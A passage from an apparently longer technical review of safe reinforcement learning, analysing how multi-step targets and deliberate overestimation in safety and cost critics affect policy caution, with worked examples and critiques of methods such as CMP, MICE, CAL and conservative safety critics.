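A longer target replaces part of the critic's prediction with events that the agent recorded. If the prediction was too low, recorded failures raise it, and if it was too high, recorded safe steps lower it. The recording can also mislead, because the agent may have changed its policy since, and because a single run shows only one of several possible futures. Longer targets can therefore push a policy in either direction, depending on which error they remove and which they add. ("More cautious" here means that the policy avoids more actions, whether or not those actions are in fact dangerous.)

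The examples in the next three subsections use invented numbers. When an example includes a filter, the filter blocks any action with an estimated failure probability above 0.1.

### A critic that starts out wrong

Multi-step targets can make a policy more cautious when caution is justified. Suppose an agent keeps entering the corridor from earlier, where failure is certain 20 steps after the entrance. Its critic estimates the discounted failure probability with $\gamma=0.99$, and starts with the correct value, 1, for the last cell and 0 everywhere else. With one-step updates, the estimate at the entrance stays at 0 until the twentieth sweep, when it rises to 0.82. With ten-step targets, it rises on the second sweep, because each sweep carries the value back ten cells. If the agent makes one run before each sweep, it fails 20 times with one-step updates before the filter stops it, and twice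 with ten-step targets.

The difference is temporary because both targets have the same fixed point, and after 20 sweeps the two filters behave identically. λ-Reachability is an exception because raising $\lambda$ also moves its fixed point closer to the true worst moment, so its warnings keep coming earlier however long training continues.

Now suppose the whole region is harmless but the critic starts at 0.5 everywhere, much as SQRL's early critic predicted that most actions would fail. The filter blocks every action until the estimate drops below 0.1. That takes 161 sweeps with one-step updates and 17 with ten-step targets. The longer target makes the policy less cautious, again with good reason. (The undiscounted worst-moment target is an exception, since it never clears a false alarm.)

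In practice, a critic that underestimates danger is easier to correct than one that overestimates it. An agent with an overconfident critic enters the corridor and records the failure. If the critic instead predicts danger everywhere, the filter may keep the agent out of the harmless region, leaving no data to show that the region is safe, whatever the target length. SQRL's fallback, which takes the least risky of the blocked actions, still collects some data, but perhaps not about the actions the task needs.

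The same reasoning covers errors that arise during training. If every round of fitting makes the critic's cost estimates slightly too low, ten-step targets accumulate about a tenth as much error as one-step targets, so the estimates are higher. Gao and colleagues argue that cost critics tend to underestimate, because training favours actions with low predicted cost. If they are right, longer targets should usually make the policy more cautious for this reason alone. When failures are rare, noise can hide the effect for a while.

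A longer target can also make states look safer than they are. In λ-Reachability, a lower $\delta$ makes the target leave out any danger beyond the observed steps more often. When Chen and colleagues lowered $\delta$ from 0.99 to 0.5 and kept $\lambda$ at 0.99, the share of doomed states that the critic rated as safe rose from 0.2% to 17.5% on flat ground, and from 6% to 22% with thrown balls. Looking further ahead therefore added caution only when the target usually included the critic's estimate of what came after the observed steps.

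### Old data from a different policy

Suppose the first recorded action is safe, but the behaviour policy then took a 30% risk of failure on each of the next four steps. The current policy is careful and would face no risk on any of them. A five-step target, without a discount or a correction for the change of policy, is 1 for runs that failed and 0 for the rest. On average it is

$$1-0.7^4\approx 0.76,$$

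where the careful policy would face 0. The one-step target uses only the first recorded action, then asks the critic about the careful policy's next action. If the critic is right about that action, the target is 0.

The filter now blocks a safe action. More training on the same data won't fix this, because every five-step target still includes the risk from four steps taken by the policy that collected the data. The remedies are newer data or a correction such as Retrace.

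The error reverses if the old policy was more careful than the new one. Suppose a human operator drove a robot cautiously through the four steps, and the new policy takes a 30% risk on each. The five-step target is then 0, but the true value is 0.76. An agent that starts out reckless and becomes more careful will therefore tend to be too cautious when it learns from its old data. An agent that learns from careful demonstrations, or from runs under a strict filter, may not be cautious enough.

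Averaging over target lengths softens the error less than it seems to. With the reckless data and $\lambda=0.8$, the targets of one to five steps average 0, 0.3, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76, and their weighted average is 0.49. But this assumes that the critic's predictions for the careful policy are still correct. Training raises those predictions too, and they feed into later targets. The estimate settles at

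$$1-(1-0.8\cdot 0.3)^4\approx 0.67.$$

This is the risk of a policy that takes the behaviour policy's action with probability 0.8 at each step and the careful action otherwise. In general, without a correction, $\lambda$-weighted targets evaluate a mixture of the two policies that follows the behaviour policy with probability $\lambda$ at each step.

If the old policy was equally reckless after every available action, multi-step estimates overstate the danger of each action by the same amount. This makes a filter more cautious, because more actions exceed its danger threshold. It doesn't make an actor with a fixed penalty on danger more cautious, because the ranking of the actions stays the same.

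### Random transitions and the worst moment

Suppose a robot stands exactly on the line it must not cross, so its danger signal is 0. On the next step the signal is −1, and on the last step it is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The data are fresh, there is no discount, and the critic is fully trained.

One-step updates work backwards from the end. From the middle state, the highest signal is +1 in half of the runs and −1 in the others, so the value of that state is 0. The value of the first state is the larger of its own signal and that average, $\max\{0,0\}=0$. A multi-step target takes the maximum along each run before averaging. The worst signal is +1 in half of the runs. In the other half it is the starting signal, 0, because the later −1 doesn't lower the maximum, so the average over all runs is 0.5.

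The difference comes from the shape of the maximum. For a fixed earlier signal $m$, the function $\max\{m,x\}$ is flat until $x$ reaches $m$ and then rises, which makes it *convex*. A convex function's average over random inputs is never below its value at the average input, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\max\{m,X\}]\ \ge\ \max\{m,\ \mathbb{E}[X]\}.$$

One-step updates average the later outcomes before comparing them with the earlier signal, as on the right-hand side of the inequality, while multi-step targets compare first and then average. Applying the inequality at every state shows that the multi-step value is always at least as high as the one-step value. More training can't remove the difference, because the updates have different fixed points.

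The two methods differ only when an earlier signal lies between the possible later ones. If the robot had started at −1, both would have given 0. The problem therefore affects robots that are already close to danger and may get closer, which is when a safety value matters most.

A policy that must keep the value at or below zero could accept the first state with one-step updates but not with the longer target. Rejecting it seems right, since half of the runs cross the line. The longer target's value of 0.5 matches the failure probability only because the bad outcome is +1. If the bad outcome were +3, the failure probability would be the same, but the longer target would give 1.5 and the one-step update 1.

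Total cost doesn't have this problem as long as the policy being evaluated collected the data. Adding a known cost $c$ to a random later cost $X$ gives $\mathbb{E}[c+X]=c+\mathbb{E}[X]$, so it doesn't matter whether we add or average first. If the costs are 0, 0 and then 1 or 0 with equal probability, one-step and multi-step estimates both give 0.5. The failure probability doesn't have the problem either, because its equation only multiplies the later estimate by 0 or 1, depending on whether the agent has already failed.

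Chen and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that each state has only one possible future. But even in a predictable environment, a policy that picks its actions at random makes the future random. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) addresses this by defining the value of such a policy as a nested expectation, which averages at each step before taking the next maximum. The one-step equation then holds by definition, but the value is no longer the average, over runs, of each run's worst moment.

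*Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also defines its value through a one-step equation for random policies, and estimates advantages from λ-weighted returns. The two can disagree if a return takes the maximum along a sampled run, because its average can then exceed the nested value. In the example above, λ-weighted targets give $0.5\lambda$, or 0.4 at $\lambda=0.8$, so $\lambda$ changes the learned value as well as the speed of learning. For a value that tracks the closest approach to a target, the return takes a minimum instead and its average can fall below the nested value, so longer returns make the target look easier to reach.

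### CMP: a longer target that adds caution by design

In Competence Manifold Projection (*CMP*), the longer target raises the danger estimate for a known reason. Researchers at Tsinghua University released the method in April 2026. Their robot, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with an arm, has to move its gripper along a commanded path. Drifting position sensors or an unreasonable user can produce commands the robot never learned to carry out, and it may fall if it tries.

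One network compresses each command into six numbers, the *latent command* $z$, and another turns $z$ into joint movements. A safety critic estimates the probability that the robot stays safe forever if it carries out $z$ now and receives the best possible latent commands afterwards. Subtracting everything from 1 turns this into a danger estimate $D(s,z)$, with the target

$$y_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the robot fails,}\\ 0 & \text{if time runs out,}\\ (1-\lambda)\,D(s_{t+1},0)+\lambda\,y_{t+1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

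The robot fails when its torso, upper legs or arm touches the ground. The equation has no discount, so the estimates have to be based on the known values at the ends of episodes.

Searching for the best later command would take a lot of computation, so the target uses $z=0$ instead. Training pushes safer commands towards zero, so this is a reasonable substitute. In a check on 100 states, the critic's safety estimate for $z=0$ was on average 2.5% lower than the best estimate a search found, and at worst 5.2% lower.

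According to an appendix, the danger estimate rises, or at least doesn't fall, as the target includes more observed steps. With one step, the target assumes ideal commands from the next state onwards, which matches the definition. Each further step replaces an ideal command with one that the robot actually received in training, which can't be safer than the ideal one. A higher $\lambda$ moves the estimate from the best achievable safety towards the safety of the current policy.

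The problem with old data also arises here, although these data are fresh. The robot's ordinary training commands correspond to the reckless behaviour policy, and the ideal commands correspond to the careful one. The proof assumes a correct critic at the end of the observed steps, but the mixture result describes what the critic learns in the long run. At $\lambda=0.8$, the critic's estimate should approach the danger of receiving an ordinary training command on four steps out of five and the zero command on the fifth. This is considerably closer to the safety of the current policy than to the best achievable safety.

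*CMP* argues for $\lambda = 0.8$ as a compromise between fast learning and a less noisy estimate that stays closer to the best achievable safety. But it reports no ablation of $\lambda$, so its experiments don't show how much caution the longer target added or what disadvantages came with it.

Human judgements give a rough check on the critic's overall error. Five people judged, for each of 500 states from runs with unfamiliar commands, whether the best possible commands could still save the robot. When the critic's danger estimate was above 0.4, people agreed that the robot was lost in 97.7% of cases. But the estimate was 0.4 or less in almost half of the cases that people considered lost. If the people were right, the trained critic mainly underestimated danger, whereas the proof predicts that the target overestimates it. People may also have judged some robots lost that could have recovered.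 One of the three failures in 45 hardware trials happened because a critic overestimated safety.

### The trade-off that CMP did measure

*CMP* has a separate control for caution. Training arranges the latent commands so that riskier ones lie further from zero. During deployment, the program shortens any latent command longer than a chosen radius. A smaller radius keeps the robot closer to behaviour it has mastered but makes it follow commands less closely.

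The table shows simulated results for 13-second runs. "Rear targets" are gripper paths behind the robot, which training didn't include, and "sensor faults" are sudden errors in the position signal.

| Radius | Survival, familiar commands | Position error, familiar commands | Survival, rear targets | Survival, sensor faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84.2% | 15.6 cm | 82.5% | 56.7% |
| 1.5 | 95.2% | 6.0 cm | 62.4% | 49.7% |
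| 2.0 | 94.7% | 4.5 cm | 46.9% | 40.3% |
| 2.5 | 91.3% | 4.1 cm | 34.1% | 34.5% |
| 3.0 | 94.7% | 3.8 cm | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 3.5 cm | 5.1% | 16.1% |

A radius of 100 effectively switches off the limit. Reducing it to 2.0, the setting used in the main comparison, raised survival on rear targets from 5% to 47% and added only 1 cm of error on familiar commands. The robot mostly survived the rear targets by not reaching them, with an average position error of 79 cm. At a radius of 1.0, the most restrictive setting, survival on familiar commands fell to 84%, evidently because shortening a command that far interfered with movements the robot needed to stay upright.

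Every row uses $\lambda=0.8$, so the length of the target can't explain the trade-off. A uniform rise in the danger estimates might not have made the robot more cautious, because *CMP* compares each estimate with the training batch's average when it arranges the latent commands, which largely cancels out a shift common to all of them. A change in $\lambda$ would matter if it raised some estimates more than others.

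### A critic that chooses where to practise

*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues, September 2026) describes a critic with an n-step target for the distribution of future costs. The method comes from ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged robots. However, the experiments on the company's ANYmal-D robot used $n=1$ and did not compare it with longer targets.

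The program uses this critic's predictions to choose the terrain and disturbances that the simulated robot practises on, not to block actions or add a penalty to the training objective. The robot therefore practises more often in situations with higher danger estimates. If a longer target raised the estimates, the robot would practise more in dangerous places, but its policy wouldn't necessarily become more cautious.

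One ablation bears indirectly on target length. It replaced the critic's predictions with the costs of whole recorded episodes, averaged over the worst episodes for each kind of terrain. The policy trained with the critic completed 93.1% of test episodes without falling, compared with 91.4% for the one trained with recorded costs. This difference of 1.7 percentage points had a standard deviation of 3.8 over six training runs, so it may be due to chance. The two versions also differ in more than target length, because the critic gives an estimate for each state, while the recorded costs give only one for each kind of terrain.

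The hardware results show that fewer violations don't necessarily mean a more cautious policy. Robots trained this way hit their lower legs on a step in 10.7 of 100 crossings, compared with 29.0 for robots whose training favoured terrain on which their performance was changing fastest. Foot scuffs, which the cost didn't count, were about twice as common, at 29.0 against 14.3 per 100 crossings. On a staircase, lower-leg collisions fell from 33 trials out of 50 to none, at almost the same walking speed as the standard policy. A robot that climbs at the same speed with fewer collisions has become more skilful, at least by this measure of danger, not just more reluctant to move.

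### Policies compared side by side

An experiment has to report both reward and violations to show how a longer target affects caution. The policy has probably become more cautious if both fall and less cautious if both rise. If violations fall while reward rises, extra caution alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Few published experiments change only the length of the safety target, train a policy with each version and report the results of both. Two come from the same laboratory. In the SafeTAC comparison, the longer target reduced violations and raised the score, while in SDAC's ablation, violations and score both fell as $\lambda$ rose. The one-step version in the SafeTAC comparison barely learned its task, so that comparison is partly between a policy that works and one that doesn't.

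*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that the safety critic's errors were large enough to stop the agent from learning safe policies, and that standard techniques for reducing such errors didn't help. The paper attributes the errors to one-step updates, reused data, and camera images that show only part of the state. Multi-step targets might have prevented the failure, but the paper kept the same targets and set the Lagrange multiplier from the costs of fresh runs instead of the critic's predictions. It is therefore unknown how much the one-step updates contributed.

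Tying the multiplier to measured cost also limits how a longer target can affect caution. If the cost limit restricts the policy at all, average cost ends up near that limit once training settles, whether the critic's estimates are high or low. A better target would then give more reward at the same cost, and perhaps fewer violations during training.

*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) comes closest to a recent test. It notes that larger values of $n$, such as 10, improved performance on the navigation tasks of Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated safety tests. Better performance could mean more reward, less cost or both, so the remark alone doesn't show whether the policies became more or less cautious.

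However, their method would allow a proper test. The policy receives its cost budget as an input, so one trained agent can run under many budgets. In a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals, the agent's return rose with the budget. Plotting return against measured cost across budgets, with one curve for a one-step critic and another for a ten-step critic, would separate the effect of caution from the effect of accuracy. A more cautious policy would move down the same curve, to lower cost and lower return, while a more accurate critic should raise the return at every level of cost.

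## Why do cost critics underestimate danger, and what does deliberate overestimation cost?

Whether a better target makes a policy more or less cautious depends on whether the critic was underestimating or overestimating cost. Critics can generally be expected to underestimate total cost, because the policy is trained to choose actions with a low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by mistake.

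Suppose action A has a true future cost of 10 and action B has a true future cost of 11. The critic's prediction for each action is either 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability, and the two errors are independent. Each prediction is therefore right on average. The policy chooses the action with the lower predicted cost.

| Predicted cost of A | Predicted cost of B | Choice | Predicted cost of the choice | True cost of the choice |
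|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | A | 8 | 10 |
| 8 | 13 | A | 8 | 10 |
| 12 | 9 | B | 9 | 11 |
| 12 | 13 | A | 12 | 10 |
| Average | | | 9.25 | 10.25 |

The critic predicts an average cost of 9.25 for the chosen action, which really costs 10.25. With a limit of 10, the policy appears to comply but doesn't. In general, if the errors $\epsilon_a$ average zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a\,(Q_C(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big]\ \le\ \min_a Q_C(s,a).$$

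The lowest predicted cost can't be higher than the prediction for the action with the lowest true cost. That prediction's error averages zero, so the lowest predicted cost is, on average, no higher than the lowest true cost.

The bias is largest when several actions have nearly equal true costs. If B had a true cost of 20, its lowest possible prediction would be 18, so A would always have the lower prediction and the bias would disappear. With ten actions that all cost 10, the lowest prediction is 8 unless all ten errors are positive, which happens once in 1,024 cases.

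Reward critics overestimate for the same reason that cost critics underestimate. A policy that seeks high predicted reward picks actions whose reward the critic happens to overestimate. Both errors make the policy look better than it is. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that errors in cost estimates do more harm, because the algorithm compares those estimates with a fixed limit. Kim and colleagues made the same argument for SafeTAC.

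An agent usually learns by trying an action that it overestimated the reward or underestimated the cost. The first error leaves it with less reward than expected, while the second makes it violate a safety constraint.

Van Hasselt introduced double Q-learning in 2010 and later adapted it to deep networks with Guez and Silver. It removes much of the bias in reward estimates by choosing the action with one set of predictions and evaluating it with another. In the example, a second critic with independent errors would on average predict the correct value, 10.25, for the chosen action. Gao and colleagues note that the method works less well for actor-critic methods, because the policy changes slowly and the two sets of predictions stay similar.

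### The bias without an explicit minimum

Most safe reinforcement learning methods evaluate the current policy, so their targets contain no minimum. The selection happens in the actor instead. To show this, Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, a method that corrects reward overestimation. Starting from the same policy, imagine one small update that follows the critic's predictions and gives $\hat\pi$, and another that follows the true costs and gives $\pi^*$. Averaged over the critic's errors,

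$$\hat Q_C(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \hat Q_C(\pi^*)\ \le\ Q_C(\pi^*)\ \le\ Q_C(\hat\pi).$$

The first inequality holds because $\hat\pi$ lowers the predicted cost as much as a small step can. The last holds because $\pi^*$ does the same for the true cost. The middle one assumes that the critic does not overestimate the cost of $\pi^*$ on average, which is true of an unbiased critic. Under this assumption, the three inequalities together imply that the critic underestimates the cost of the policy it was just used to produce.

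This argument assumes an update that only reduces cost. When cost is instead a penalty in the objective, the actor favors actions with underestimated costs more strongly as the multiplier $\nu$ grows. When $\nu$ is zero, the actor ignores the cost critic, so it doesn't select for underestimated costs. The bias should therefore be strongest when the policy is exceeding its cost limit and $\nu$ is high.

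One-step targets then pass the error back to earlier states. Like any error that recurs in training, it can build up to about ten times what it would with ten-step targets.

### Measured gaps between predictions and costs

Gao and colleagues measured the gap in two established methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) improves the policy in small steps while keeping its predicted cost under the limit. PID Lagrangian sets the multiplier from the current excess cost, its running total and its rate of change. For various states, the researchers compared the critic's prediction with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The predictions stayed well below the measured costs during training in both methods and several environments. The paper plots these gaps but doesn't give their numerical values.

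Both baselines compute cost advantages by generalised advantage estimation with a coefficient of 0.95, so they use 20 observed steps on average rather than one. The paper doesn't specify the critic's training target. If it is the matching λ-weighted target, an error that recurs in every round of training builds up to about 6 times its original size, compared with 100 times for a one-step target. If it is the total cost of the recorded run, the critic's errors don't feed into its later targets. Whichever target was used, the critics still underestimated cost, so longer targets alone probably don't fix the problem.

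The measurements also fit the derivation less well than Gao and colleagues suggest. In these two baselines, the actor learns from the costs of fresh runs and uses the critic only to judge whether those costs were higher or lower than usual, rather than following the critic's slope. A critic network that starts near zero and hasn't yet learned the true costs would produce the same gap. Starting the critic too high would distinguish the two explanations, because slow learning would leave the predictions too high, while selection would still pull them down.

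A constant error in the critic also wouldn't explain why these methods break their limits, because both compare the limit with the measured cost of fresh runs, so such an error is harmless. The critic would cause violations only if it underestimated the cost of some states or actions more than others. Gao and colleagues argue that it does so in high-cost regions, but their curves combine the states and can't confirm this.

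Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm. The derivation applies directly to SAC-Lag because its actor follows the slope of the cost critic. On two example tasks, they compared the critic's predictions with the average cost of 100 episodes and reported severe underestimation and poor compliance with the limit. Even here, selection may not be the only cause, because SAC-Lag also learns from old data, which makes the critic's errors larger.

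### Extra cost near remembered danger

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises the cost of states that resemble recent trouble. The program stores every state in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It compresses these states with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances, and then compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory. If $l_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$, the *intrinsic cost* is

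$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{l_i^2+0.001}}.$$

Before normalisation, a state that coincides with ten stored ones has an intrinsic cost of 3.16. This falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 from all ten, and to 0.10 at a distance of 1. The critic's target uses $c+\beta c^I$ instead of the observed cost $c$, so the intrinsic cost also raises the estimates for states that lead towards the stored ones.

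The weight $\beta$ should keep the correction from going too far. The program estimates the critic's error $e_n$ at update $n$ by comparing its prediction with the discounted cost of recorded runs, and then sets

$$\beta_{n+1}=\max\Big\{0,\ \gamma^n\Big(\beta_n-\frac{\eta\,e_n}{c^I}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A prediction that is too high lowers the weight, and one that is too low raises it. The factor $\gamma^n$ shrinks the weight in either case. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 0.37 at the hundredth update and 0.007 at the five-hundredth.

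Gao and colleagues prove that their critic converges to the correct cost value, but the proof relies on $\gamma^n$ shrinking the added cost to zero. It also assumes a tabular critic, for which the selection bias would fade as well. The theorem therefore doesn't show that MICE can correct a neural network that keeps underestimating cost late in training.

The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each method trained for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the cost limit far less than the baselines on the navigation tasks, with similar or higher reward, and never exceeded it on the running tasks. Its predictions came close to the measured costs. On a few tasks a baseline earned more reward than MICE, but only while exceeding the cost limit, so those rewards aren't comparable.

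Taking the higher of two critics' predictions, the opposite of what TD3 does, reduced the underestimation on two navigation tasks but didn't remove it. MICE complied better with the cost limit and earned more reward.

Some of MICE's improvement in safety might come from an effectively stricter limit on real cost. MICE applies the limit to the sum of real and intrinsic cost, so with a limit of 25 and an expected total intrinsic cost of 5, the policy's expected real cost has to stay under 20. The paper's worst-case bound is CPO's bound minus the expected intrinsic cost, and CPO would get the same bound if its limit were lowered by that amount. The paper reports no baseline with such a limit.

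An ablation that comes close to that control replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, which raises the estimate equally for dangerous and harmless states. All three versions earned less reward than MICE, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. So where the extra cost is added seems to matter, and a higher estimate isn't automatically safer.

### A margin where critics disagree

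Wu and colleagues don't need a memory of dangerous states. They train several cost critics on the same data from different initial weights and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The estimate is the mean prediction plus $k$ standard deviations, known as an *upper confidence bound*. Suppose four critics rate two actions:

| Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimate, k = 0.5 | Estimate, k = 2 |
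|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, 20, 20, 22 | 20 | 1.4 | 20.7 | 22.8 |
| 8, 14, 26, 32 | 20 | 9.5 | 24.7 | 39.0 |

The actions have equal mean predicted costs, but the policy is now more likely to choose the one for which the critics' predictions agree. The algorithm also uses this estimate to update the multiplier, so it constrains the policy as if its cost were higher than the critics' mean prediction. This rules out some policies that comply with the limit, perhaps including the best one.

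To win back the lost reward, Wu and colleagues add a second component. They replace the multiplier in the actor's update with

$$\tilde\nu=\max\{0,\ \nu+\kappa\,(\hat J_C-d)\},$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the cautious cost estimate and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adjustment. For example, with $\nu=1$, $\kappa=0.1$ and a limit of 25, an estimate of 30 raises the penalty to 1.5 at once, and an estimate of 20 lowers it to 0.5. An ordinary multiplier changes only gradually, so it can overshoot in both directions. With smaller swings, the policy collects more data around its current behaviour, the critics come to agree there, and the safety margin shrinks by itself.

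In the experiments, the spread between critics shrank towards zero, and the overestimate approached the true cost. The combined method, conservative augmented Lagrangian (CAL), used $k=0.5$ on the two example tasks and had far fewer violations during training than a version with a much larger margin but no adjusted multiplier.

The ablation of $k$, which changes only the size of the margin, is the clearest evidence that the margin itself matters. With $k=0$, violations rose significantly, and on two button-pressing tasks the policy never settled under the limit. Too large a $k$ reduced reward, so the experiment also directly measures the reward lost to deliberate overestimation.

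The margin can also fail to produce an overestimate. On one of the button tasks, the upper confidence bound did not exceed the true cost early in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the rarity of costs there. Critics trained on few costs may all make similar predictions that are too low, and the similarity keeps the margin small.

Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on an advertising platform, with 204.8 million bids from 47,244 advertisers over four weeks. The policy had to maximise what advertisers paid while meeting each advertiser's target return, and it could change only once a week. In the fourth week, CAL brought in 226 in normalised payments and missed 17.3% of the targets, while the best of the four baselines brought in 96 and missed 19.5%. Caution alone can't explain higher payments with fewer misses, but without a run at $k=0$ the result doesn't show what the margin contributed.

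### A penalty that raises predicted failure

Conservative estimates of failure go back to the period of SQRL. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, using only a signal that marks whether the agent has failed. They added a penalty to the usual squared error, so that training minimises

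$$\omega\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}[Q_F(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_F(s,a)]\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim b}\big[(Q_F(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

Here $b$ is the behaviour policy, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the one-step target, while $\omega$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training now raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy takes and lowers it for actions in the data. For a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the effect of one complete update:

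$$Q_F(s,a)=y+\omega\Big(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{b(a|s)}-1\Big).$$

In the earlier example of a robot near a line, the behaviour policy accelerated with probability 0.8, and the current policy does so with probability 0.1. With $\omega=0.02$, the predicted risk of braking rises by 0.07 and that of accelerating falls by 0.0175. Averaged over the current policy's actions, the estimate rises by about 0.06, so it is conservative for the policy as a whole. But the change for each action depends on how much more often the current policy takes it than the behaviour policy did, not on how dangerous it is, so here the penalty makes the safer action look worse. When the data come from the current policy, the two terms cancel and the penalty disappears.

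The critic also filters actions while the agent explores. The program draws up to 100 candidates and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Selecting the lowest prediction is also what causes underestimation, so part of the deliberate overestimate only offsets the filter's effect.

The filter's threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between the allowed failure rate and the previous training round's failure rate. With an allowed rate of 0.03, as in the main experiments, and $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold can't exceed 0.0003. If the previous round had more failures than allowed, the threshold is negative, and no candidate can pass because probabilities can't be negative. In practice, the program must often fall back on the least risky candidate.

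### What the failure bound requires

Bharadhwaj and colleagues bound the failure probability after each policy update. With $d$ as the allowed probability, their theorem states that, with high probability,

$$J_F(\pi_{\text{new}})\ \le\ d+\zeta-\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The sampling error $\zeta$ shrinks as the agent collects more data. The average amount by which the critic overstates the cost advantage is $\Delta$. The number $\delta$ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and $A$ is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. Overestimation therefore tightens the bound, while large policy changes loosen it.

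At the common settings $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, the last term equals 1,400 times $A$. Even if $A$ is 0.01, the term is 14, which is useless as a bound on a probability. To cancel it, the critic would have to overstate the advantage by 0.14 on average, nearly five times the allowed failure rate of 0.03.

The theorem also assumes that each update solves the constrained problem, so some policy within reach must satisfy the constraint. A larger $\Delta$ makes the constraint harder to satisfy. If the overestimate pushed the bound below zero, no policy could meet it and the assumption would fail. The analysis also doesn't fully account for neural network errors early in training, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge. They still saw failures when they set the allowed rate to zero, which is unavoidable when an agent learns about danger only from its own failures.

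A second theorem concerns the speed of learning. After $T$ updates, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward is at most

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal A|}{\eta T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2T}+\frac{K}{\eta T}\sum_{t<T}\nu_t,\qquad K\le(1-d)+\frac{4\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions and $\eta$ the learning rate. The safety constraint adds the last of the three terms. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a stricter limit, meaning a smaller $d$, raises $K$ and so slows learning. The effect is tiny, however. At the settings above, lowering $d$ from 0.1 to 0 raises $K$ by 0.1, from a starting value of about 5,600. If a strict limit slows learning noticeably, it must do so mainly through the multipliers $\nu_t$, which stay higher for longer when the limit is hard to meet.

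The paper argues that the sum of the multipliers stays bounded because each multiplier only decreases during training. But the usual update raises a multiplier whenever estimated failures exceed the limit, which is likely early in training.

In a third theorem, the allowed failure rate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt t$ as training goes on. The total number of failures then grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, where $T$ now counts the steps of experience, so four times as much experience doubles the bound on failures. The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions.

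The experiments used five simulated tasks, in which a point or a car avoids traps, a robot arm pushes a block, and a four-legged robot walks. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration, with similar or better reward. CPO and an ensemble-based critic also came close to zero failures eventually, but took longer. With stricter limits, failures fell and reward rose more slowly, as the theory predicts. That test varied the limit, not the strength of the penalty, so it doesn't show how much a conservative critic slows the rise in reward.

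### Does overestimation flatten the cost map?

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that conservative critics overestimate cost across the whole environment, which makes dangerous actions hard to distinguish from merely unfamiliar ones. An actor learns from the critic's slope, which is how much the predicted cost changes when the action changes. If the critic predicts almost the same cost for harmless and dangerous actions, the slope is small and the policy gets little guidance.

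Raising every estimate by the same amount doesn't change any slopes, so the objection applies only when low estimates are raised more than high ones, or when all estimates are pushed against an upper cap. Bethell and colleagues call both of these cases "uniform inflation".

Their alternative, the *uncertain safety critic*, applies the conservative penalty mainly where the critic is unsure. It measures uncertainty by asking how well the other samples in a training batch determine the prediction. If $g$ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights, and $g_i$ the gradient for sample $i$, then

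$$u=g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top+\epsilon I\Big)^{-1}g,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ a small number that keeps the inverse well defined. For a critic with a single weight and all gradients equal to 1, a batch of 100 samples gives $u\approx0.01$, while a sample on its own gives $u\approx1$. The penalty's weight is $\log(1+u)$, doubled when the predicted cost is above the batch average. The isolated sample therefore gets a weight of 0.69, or 1.39 if it looks costly, and a sample from the full batch gets 0.01 or 0.02.

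A further step tries to reduce the uncertainty. The program picks the most uncertain samples and moves their predictions towards a weighted average of the costs of nearby samples, in which closer samples count more. It limits how far each prediction may move.

Minimising the penalty as printed lowers the predicted cost of randomly drawn alternative actions relative to the recorded one. This is the opposite of what the 2020 penalty does, and it contradicts the paper's own explanation that the loss rises when the alternatives look safer. The shorter version that Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) presented at a conference on autonomous agents prints the formula with the same sign. The sign could be a misprint, in which case the experiments used the method described in the text. If the experiments used the printed formula, the method isn't a conservative critic in the intended sense, and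 its results provide little evidence about whether weighting by uncertainty works.

### Where the 40% and the 83% come from

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations and 83% less error in the cost gradient. The table shows their training results, averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the average episode cost, then the reward. "No safety method" is DDPG, the algorithm to which they added all three critics.

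| Task (cost limit) | No safety method | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 1.05, 6.57 | 1.02, 6.60 | 1.03, 6.56 | 0.96, 6.55 |
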